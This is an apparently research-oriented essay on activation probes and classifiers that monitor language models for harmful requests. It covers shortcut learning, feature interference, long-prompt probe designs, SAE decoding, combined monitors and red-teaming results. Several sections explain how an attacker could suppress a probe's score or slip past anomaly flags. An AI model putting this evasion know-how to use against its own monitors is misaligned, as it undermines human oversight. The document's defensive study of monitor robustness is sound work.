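A second test in the paper avoids this problem by comparing harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes did poorly on this test too. The paper proposes training probes on such pairs, a method it calls Contrastive Intent Probing, and reports that in a preliminary pilot this made them substantially more robust on same-vocabulary pairs. *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks* takes a related approach, using pairs that vary a prompt's goal and presentation separately so that a detector can learn to distinguish the two.

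Paired texts help because a feature that is equally active in both adds nothing to the gap between their scores, so a probe can widen the gap only by using features whose activity differs between them.

However, a probe can rank every pair correctly and still have a bad threshold. The probe at the start of this section gives a harmful request with dangerous vocabulary a score of 1 and a harmless request with the same vocabulary a score of 0.6. The order is right, but both scores exceed the threshold of 0.5. Training that rewards only the difference within each pair does not penalize the probe's overlap of 0.6 with vocabulary. It must also require a single threshold to work for all pairs, including those with little dangerous vocabulary.

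### Separable intent in twelve models

Llorente-Saguer reports much better results for linear probes. He fitted them on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, using 12 small models from four families. His best method reached an average AUC of 0.982. Other developers had removed the tendency to refuse from some of these models, and the AUC for those was within 0.003 of the AUC for the ordinary chat versions. The probes therefore don't depend on the model refusing.

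Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUC above 0.99. As a control, Llorente-Saguer deleted the final punctuation before fitting any probe.

He then tested the probes on two sets of harmful prompts that he hadn't used for fitting, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The probes distinguished these from Alpaca prompts with an average AUC of about 0.96, and from XSTest prompts with an average of 0.975 to 0.979. XSTest contains harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The lowest AUC for any single model was 0.941. Random directions did much worse, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.74, and so did a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model.

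None of these controls tests whether a detector that only counts words would do as well. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) ran that test with nearly the same data. It used one detector that counted words and another that counted short character sequences, both also trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. They separated new AdvBench prompts from XSTest with AUCs of 0.976 and 0.987, and at their chosen thresholds they flagged only 4.8% and 0.8% of the XSTest prompts. XSTest is therefore a weaker control than it seems, and a high AUC on these datasets doesn't show that a probe detects intent.

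### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz also tested activation probes on harder comparisons, using an adapted version of Llorente-Saguer's method on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 450 pairs of requests, with 70 in the main set. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one was harmful and the other was legitimate. For example, one might ask for help deploying a malicious program and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

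| Detector | Training examples | AUC, AdvBench and XSTest | AUC, same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |
| Activation probes | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Word or character counts | Same-topic pairs | – | 0.954–0.955 |
| Activation classifiers | Same-topic pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |

The first two rows show how both findings can be true. A linear probe easily separates harmful and harmless requests from different collections, as Llorente-Saguer found, but much of that success doesn't require detecting intent. On same-topic pairs, performance fell almost to chance for word counts but not for the activation probes, so the probes had picked up something beyond vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) found the same on a different task, identifying which capabilities a request calls for. On 220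 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were about 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for two text-based classifiers.

Thresholds also explain some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on a threshold, whereas AUC depends only on how the texts rank by score. If every harmful text in a new collection scored 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1, the AUC would be 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful text.

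In Schwarz's main test, the probes scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83–93% of pairs. But at thresholds chosen on the original data, they flagged 69–99% of the harmless partners, compared with at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts. We would expect this from a probe that detects the dangerous topic and, more weakly, the intent. New thresholds fitted to some of the pairs still gave an average error of 23–33% on the others, so the way the probes ranked requests also caused errors.

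Classifiers fitted by other methods to the same training examples and activations had false-alarm rates of at most 21% but caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests. A developer who saw only those misses might suspect interference, though the first method had produced mostly false alarms from the same training data.

Training classifiers on the pairs themselves largely solved the problem in the three models tested. These classifiers also worked on two other sets of pairs, with AUCs of 0.930 to 0.982. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate most pairs, which suggests that the original training examples were the main difficulty. However, the new classifiers also read a different token and layer, so the improvement isn't due to the examples alone.

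The new training examples may have had shortcuts of their own, since matching the pairs by topic evidently didn't remove every difference in wording. A classifier trained on the pairs' word counts reached an AUC of about 0.95, and a language model judged only 72% of the pairs to have the same kind of phrasing. On the main set, adding activations to text-based predictions did not detectably improve them.

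### What each cause predicts

Suppose the probe at the start of this section also has an overlap of −0.6 with tax because of how the model arranges its features. Suppose too that no training example mentions tax. The developer retrains the probe on examples in which harmful and harmless requests use the same vocabulary. Ideally, its overlap with intent rises to 1 and its overlap with vocabulary falls to 0. The plain-language request then scores 1 and the history lesson scores 0, so both errors disappear. But the new examples don't train the probe to cancel its overlap with tax. If that overlap stays the same, a harmful request that also activates tax at strength 1 scores 0.4, and the probe still misses it.

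Better labels should therefore fix a shortcut but not interference from other features. This test works only if the new examples leave out the suspected interfering topic. If they include tax in both harmful and harmless requests, retraining can tilt the probe's direction away from the tax feature and remove the interference as well. Errors from either cause would then disappear, so the developer couldn't tell which had been responsible.

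Interference should also change the score in proportion to the measured overlap. If the intent feature's strength stays constant, doubling the tax feature's strength should double the drop in the score. A shortcut would do the same, since it also acts through w·vⱼ. To distinguish interference from a shortcut, one can also measure the overlap between the two feature directions, using pairs of texts that differ in only one property. If dangerous vocabulary is nearly at right angles to harmful intent but has an overlap of 0.6 with the probe vector, the model's geometry doesn't directly explain the overlap with the probe. Training the probe probably added it, either as a shortcut or as a side effect of cancelling some other feature.

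Some overlaps are due only to chance in the training sample. *Pretty Linear Liars* suggests checking whether a direction's apparent link to the concept recurs in a separate sample of prompts. If it doesn't, the probe has probably fitted noise.

Activation-based monitors can also be compared with a detector trained on the same examples that never reads activations. If both make the same errors, superposition isn't needed to explain them. Trigger words cause errors in both kinds of detector. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that, in language models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in other text, inserting one word common in attacks into a harmless prompt raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. Production-style probes, which read activations, also raise false alarms in response to keywords.

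Errors on unfamiliar inputs should become rarer when the training data include such inputs. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typos, which rarely change a request's meaning, reduced a probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adjusting the threshold couldn't restore the original performance, but adding misspelled examples to the training data cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 3.7. Probes trained on short conversations can also fail on long ones, and the compositional shift in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments is another kind of unfamiliar input.

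### When the causes overlap

The typing errors could also have caused interference. A misspelled word may activate features that rarely occur in clean text, and if their directions overlap with the probe vector, they shift the score. The input is then unfamiliar, and the probe's mistake comes from interference. More varied training data also helps here because it lets the probe cancel those overlaps. Since the improvement after retraining fits both explanations, someone would have to measure the overlaps to find out whether interference occurred.

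Shortcuts and interference can combine in a similar way. In the toy network trained on Wikipedia words, features that often occurred together had overlapping directions. If a language model stores dangerous vocabulary and harmful intent this way, a probe vector that points exactly along the intent direction will still respond to the vocabulary. A probe trained on examples in which the two always occur together will point even further toward the vocabulary direction. The first overlap comes from the model's training data and the second from the probe's, but both contribute to the same number, w·vⱼ.

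Fomin found signs of such entanglement in probes for malicious prompts. A classifier identified with 89% accuracy which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, using a model's raw activations. Fomin then removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and retrained the probe. If these directions had carried only shortcuts, the probe should have done better on datasets left out of its training, but its average accuracy on them fell by 1.75 percentage points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The change varied widely between datasets, from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. The directions therefore seem to carry both incidental information about the dataset and useful information about malicious intent.

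Six other standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets either. Removing the 14 SAE latents that Fomin had identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other latents could take their place. This makes it risky to blame an error on one feature. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes a related problem with probes trained to use only a few inputs. When several inputs are correlated, the fitting method picks among them arbitrarily, so two equally accurate probes can appear to rely on different features.

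Schwarz's results are weak evidence that interference contributed to the errors on same-topic pairs. Logistic regression used the same examples and activations as the adapted Llorente-Saguer method, but its AUC on the main set was 0.015 to 0.097 higher. Some of this gain may come from tilting the probe to cancel interference, but it could equally come from relying less on a shortcut. Schwarz didn't measure the overlaps that would distinguish the two explanations, and leaves the cause of the errors open.

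## Defences and their costs

Developers can try to limit interference by changing how a probe combines its scores across tokens, how an SAE decodes each activation, or how the model stores its features. They can also flag suspicious activations or run a second monitor. Most tests of these defences used jailbreaks or unfamiliar text and didn't measure interference, so they show whether a monitor became more reliable, but not whether it became harder to blind through interference.

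### Probes for very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, most of them computer code. A linear probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests placed in these long prompts, because a few harmful tokens hardly change the average.

An attention probe instead uses a weighted average, with learned weights that favour relevant tokens, but it still missed 88%. The weights must add up to 1, so a million irrelevant tokens can outweigh a short passage even if each has very little weight. The MultiMax design replaces the average with the highest score anywhere in the prompt. The team's choice for further tests was the window probe described earlier, which uses the highest ten-token average. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search system, tried about 2,500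 designs and found one that did about as well.

All of these designs except the simple average first pass each activation through a small neural network, so Garg and colleagues' lower bound on the number of dimensions doesn't apply to them. Other active features can still cause errors in them, however.

The table compares some of the probes with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the third column, another language model rewrote harmful requests to disguise them.

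| Monitor | Missed, long prompts | Missed, rewritten requests | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
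| Selected window design | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

(The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably contains only 61 conversations.)

The selected design largely solved the long-prompt problem. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved it, but made training 22 times as expensive. Neither helped much with the rewritten requests. The selected design missed almost as many of them as the simple average did. The linear probe with the lowest miss rate on those requests flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations.

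### What averaging does to interference

Averaging over tokens removes only the part of the interference that varies from token to token. Suppose the interference has a typical size of σ at each token and a correlation of ρ between any two tokens. Averaged over T tokens, its typical size is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/T)

In the earlier estimate with 100 active features, σ was 0.16. Averaging over 16 tokens reduces this to 0.04 if the tokens are independent, but only to 0.12 if their correlation is 0.5. In a long document about tax, the tax feature probably stays active throughout, so the correlation may be high. An attacker would also want interference that is negative at every token, because lowering every score by 0.6 lowers the average by 0.6.

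Taking the highest token score makes suppression harder but also picks out the most positive interference in harmless text. If interference is independent across tokens with σ = 0.16, its highest value is typically about 0.5 among 1,000 tokens and 0.8 among a million. Averaging over windows of 16 tokens first reduces the highest value among a million tokens to about 0.2. This may be why designs that average within windows gave fewer false alarms than most versions of MultiMax. On ordinary long prompts, Kramár and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 8% and 82% for two versions of MultiMax that differed only in size.

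### Requiring sustained evidence

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms caused by a few technical words. Its method averages a linear probe's scores over sliding 16-token windows and trains the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows, so one suspicious window isn't enough to raise an alarm. A second training term penalises uneven scores in harmless examples. Applying this penalty to harmful examples too made detection slightly worse, since real evidence of harm can be spread unevenly through a conversation.

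On conversations about biology, this raised the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B to 98.2%, from 97.4% with the probe that Cunningham and colleagues designed. The improvement was much larger at low false-alarm rates. With false alarms fixed at 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful conversations, which probably means percentage points, because the paper reports a related gain that way. The related gain was from 65.4% to 82.2% on a measure that averages detection over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving low rates extra weight. A text classifier fine-tuned from the same model scored 82.4%, with over 300 times as many trained parameters.

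The advantage didn't extend to every subject. On a broader collection of high-stakes conversations, the probe scored 66.5% and the text classifier 74.0%. He and colleagues also wrote 448 innocent prompts containing alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. All the probes and the text classifier did worse on these. The new probe's AUC was only 1.5 to 2.7 points above the older design's, and it still raised false alarms on questions about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease.

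The method protects against brief spikes more than against steady interference. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so the eight highest-scoring windows can all come from one passage of 23 tokens. In use, the probe tracks a running average in which the newest score counts for 10%. One token with strong interference barely moves this average, but constant interference reaches 90% of its full effect after 22 tokens. He et al. didn't test attackers who know how the probe works.

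Most probes read the running activation that passes from layer to layer, to which every layer adds its output. Probes that read the outputs of individual components instead did better in the experiments, by 7 to 12 points on chemistry for one type of component. These outputs may contain fewer features and therefore less interference, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Iterative decoding

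Vompa built iterative decoding into an SAE called IHT-SAE, short for iterative hard thresholding. It begins with the code a that an ordinary TopK encoder produces, and then repeats the update

a ← TopK(a + ηDᵀ(h − Da))

As in ISTA, each update uses the unexplained part of the activation, h − Da, to adjust all the strengths at once. But instead of then moving every strength towards zero, it keeps the k largest and sets the others, and any negative ones, to zero. The step size η is learned. (The SAE first subtracts a learned offset from h, which the formula leaves out.)

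This can restore a latent that the first pass dropped. Take the earlier example with harmful intent at strength 1, tax at strength 2 and an overlap of −0.4 between them. Add an absent feature, cooking, that overlaps with tax by 0.15 and not at all with harmful intent. In the first pass, harmful intent reads 0.2, tax 1.6 and cooking 0.3. If k is 2, the encoder keeps tax and cooking, and harmful intent disappears from the code. With a step size of 1, the updates then give:

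| Stage | Harmful intent | Tax | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| Update 1 | 0.84 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Update 2 | 0.82 | 1.94 | 0 |
| Update 3 | 0.97 | 1.93 | 0 |

The first update already replaces cooking with harmful intent, because the original code left most of the harmful-intent direction unexplained.

The results on real models are mixed. Vompa replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. In the image model CLIP, eight updates reduced the increase from 0.056 to 0.023. In the language model Qwen3-4B, four updates reduced it only from 0.100 to 0.098, and further updates made it worse, at 0.125 with eight and 0.132 with sixteen. A different method, matching pursuit, which adds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next, reduced the increase to 0.041. Vompa attributes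 this to a few extremely strong features in language models, which matching pursuit removes before they distort the readings of weaker ones.

These figures measure how well an SAE reproduces activations in general. They don't show whether it detects harmful intent better. Vompa also didn't test the SAE against an adversary. Every method of this kind needs an accurate dictionary, which nobody has for a language model.

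Computation is another obstacle. Each update takes about as much as a complete TopK pass. For an SAE with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, the size Goodfire used for Rakuten, one pass takes about 134 million multiplications per token, whereas a linear probe takes 4,096. Sixteen updates bring the total to about 2.3 billion, more than a quarter of what the model needs for each token. FISTA, with 100 to 300 updates, would need at least 13 billion, more than the model does. A developer could decode only the tokens that a probe flags, but successful suppression would prevent a token from being flagged.

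### Changing how the model stores features

In toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition, though in some image classifiers it increased the number of features. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that ordinary training minimises average interference, while adversarial training minimises the worst interference an attacker can cause. Reducing superposition would also reduce capacity, because superposition lets a network function like a much larger one.

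The overlap formula gives a rough idea of how much larger a model might have to be to reduce interference. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/64. Halving that overlap without dropping any features takes 16,384 dimensions. Many of a model's weight matrices grow with the square of the number of dimensions, so the model would need up to 16 times as many parameters. If it stayed the same size, it would have to drop features. Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute because it needs a new attack on each training example. Training a model to answer correctly under attack also does not necessarily reduce the overlaps that affect a monitor.

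A less demanding defence is to reserve one direction for the monitored concept, at right angles to every other feature. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy network, this kept attacks on other classes from disturbing the evidence for a protected class. Reserving one of 4,096 dimensions would raise the typical overlap between the remaining features by only about 0.01%, but reserving 1,000 dimensions for 1,000 concepts would raise it by about 15%.

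Keeping other features out of the reserved direction is difficult. A developer has no complete list of a language model's features, so training could only penalise overlaps that appear in the training text, and rare combinations might still interfere. If related features normally help the model detect harmful intent, separating them would also make the reading less accurate on familiar requests. A reserved direction doesn't prevent dilution by normalisation either, or help if earlier layers have represented the intent incorrectly. No one has yet shown that this method or adversarial training protects a monitor on a frontier language model.

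### Flagging unusual activations

A developer could flag abnormal-looking activations instead of correcting the score. One sign might be an unusually large number of active SAE latents. In the image model that Gorton and Lewis studied, a multi-step attack nearly tripled this number at the last stage, but a single-step attack hardly changed it.

An attack through unusual combinations of topics may not need many extra features. In the earlier estimate, 15 well-chosen features out of a million were enough to cancel the harmful-intent signal. If ordinary tokens have 100 active latents on average, with a standard deviation of 25, an extra 15 is well within the normal range. A limit of 175 active latents per token would miss this attack and still cause plenty of false alarms. If the counts followed a normal distribution, 0.13% of ordinary tokens would exceed the limit, and a text of 1,000 independent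 tokens would contain at least one of them about 74% of the time. Real counts would probably rise together in text that covers many subjects, such as a novel or a legal contract, so the false alarms would fall mostly on people with harmless documents of this kind. The count is useless with a TopK SAE, because the encoder never keeps more than k latents.

Another possible sign of an attack is a large reconstruction error, meaning that the SAE can't rebuild the activation accurately from its dictionary. This could reveal an activation that contains something the dictionary doesn't cover. But an unusual combination of familiar features is still a sum of directions in the dictionary, so a good SAE might rebuild it with little error, and the check would miss the attack it was meant to catch. Harmless text in a rare language or an unfamiliar file format could also trigger the check.

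Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes a change in how inputs relate to their labels from a change in the inputs alone, such as a harmless request in a new dialect. A more specific flag would add up only the negative contributions to the probe's score and trigger when the total is unusually large. It would need good estimates of the feature directions, and a determined attacker could try to stay under its limit too.

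### When a second monitor helps

Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 20% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a system that flags a request when either monitor does will miss 4% of harmful requests and flag about 2% of harmless ones. A system that flags a request only when both do will miss 36% and flag 0.01%. If the two monitors always make the same mistakes, neither rule improves on a single monitor.

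Averaging two linear probes that read the same activation gives less protection than it seems to, because the average of w₁·h and w₂·h is ½(w₁ + w₂)·h, another linear probe with the same geometric limits. Flagging an input when *either* probe passes its threshold is better, because an attacker has to lower both scores. The advantage grows with the angle between the probe vectors. If the interference is otherwise random, lowering one score by 1 lowers the other by about 0.99 when the vectors are 9 degrees apart, and by about 0.29 when they are 73 degrees apart. Llorente-Saguer measured both angles, the smaller one between probes that read activations in the same way.

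A text classifier built on another model has its own feature directions, so interference that cancels a concept in one model may not cancel it in the other. But both models can still fail on the same input if they have learned the same trigger words or if the request itself is misleading.

In 2024, *Activation Monitoring* reported that activation monitors withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker had. It also found that the two made uncorrelated errors. Later work supports combining them but not the claim that activation monitors are generally more robust. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed about twice as many rewritten requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adaptive attacks have also defeated other probes completely.

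Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated on jailbreak attempts than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier therefore worked better than combining two text classifiers. In their production system, a probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

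The classifier only checks exchanges that the probe flags, so the developers set the probe's threshold low. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, roughly 110 times as much as the whole system blocked. If scores were normally distributed, an attacker would have to get the probe's score below 1.6 standard deviations above the mean to avoid the classifier, but only below 3.3 to get past a probe that blocked 0.05% of traffic by itself.

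Kramár and colleagues' version consults a language model only when the probe's score is intermediate. It had a lower overall error than the language model alone and sent fewer than 10% of prompts to the language model, though the uncertainty in these comparisons was large.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours trying to get the system of Cunningham and colleagues to answer eight questions about weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no method that produced detailed answers to all eight. The system's extra computation was about 3.5% of what the company's previous safeguards had needed. The red-teaming is the best evidence for any defence discussed here, but it tested a whole system against people submitting queries, so it doesn't show how well the probe would resist someone with the model's weights.

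#### Monitors that follow the model's own refusal

A monitor can also share a weakness with the model it protects. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 activation monitors on 15 models. They used 2,248 prompts whose wording made harmful requests look harmless or harmless requests look harmful. The models refused about 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as its model refused.

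| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 32% |
| Small neural network, end of the request | 36% |
| Text classifier on sentence embeddings, linear | 33% |
| Text classifier on sentence embeddings, small neural network | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |
| Best-known activation method, just before the reply | 44% |

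The last row is Latent Guard, which compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activations. It caught the most at the last token before the reply, but there it mostly measured whether the model was about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues checked this on prompts that one model refused and another answered. Latent Guard's scores tended to match the decision of whichever model it was monitoring, which would not happen if they depended only on the prompt. Of the 38 monitors, only those whose scores clearly followed the model's decision reliably outperformed the model's own refusals.

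Such a monitor fails when someone persuades the model to comply, which is when it is needed most. Part of its apparent advantage also came from the researchers counting refusals by searching replies for standard phrases. In a sample of 135 harmful prompts that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

Monitors that read the end of the request were more independent of the model, but did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples. Their one clear advantage was on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class beat a text classifier by 0.11 AUC. So an activation monitor can add information that a text classifier misses, but a developer has to check that it does so for the attacks that matter.

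### Testing a defence

The choice of attacks can greatly change a defence's test results. The window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4% of requests disguised with a fixed list of published jailbreaks, but 42.5% of requests that a language model had rewritten. Testers should therefore know how the defence works and be able to adapt their attacks to it. Their skill also matters. In the paid red-teaming programme for an earlier two-stage system built by Cunningham and colleagues, participants found no method that worked on every question, but experts outside the programme used automated tools to find broadly effective ones.

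A test also has to confirm that the model's response is still harmful. Kramár and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it gets past the monitor and the response is at least as harmful as what a version of Gemini without safety training gives for the original request. Without this check, an attack that turned the request into a harmless one would count as a failure of the monitor.

Comparing defences requires a fixed false-alarm rate, since any monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more prompts. One MultiMax probe missed only 3.9% of the rewritten requests, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. A single false-alarm rate isn't enough, because it depends heavily on the harmless text used to measure it, as Schwarz's same-topic pairs showed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes at their default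 threshold flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

A threshold that limits false alarms on one kind of harmless text can also produce many on another. Mishra and colleagues found probes that far outperformed the model's refusals when they set the threshold using harmless requests with alarming words. At the same threshold, a linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while the models refused only 4%. Developers should therefore report missed detections and false alarms separately for each kind of text, including long documents and unusual mixtures of topics.

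Confirming a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless text. If a monitor flags none of n independent harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes at least 6,000 texts with no false alarms, and a developer would need that many for each kind of text the claim covers.
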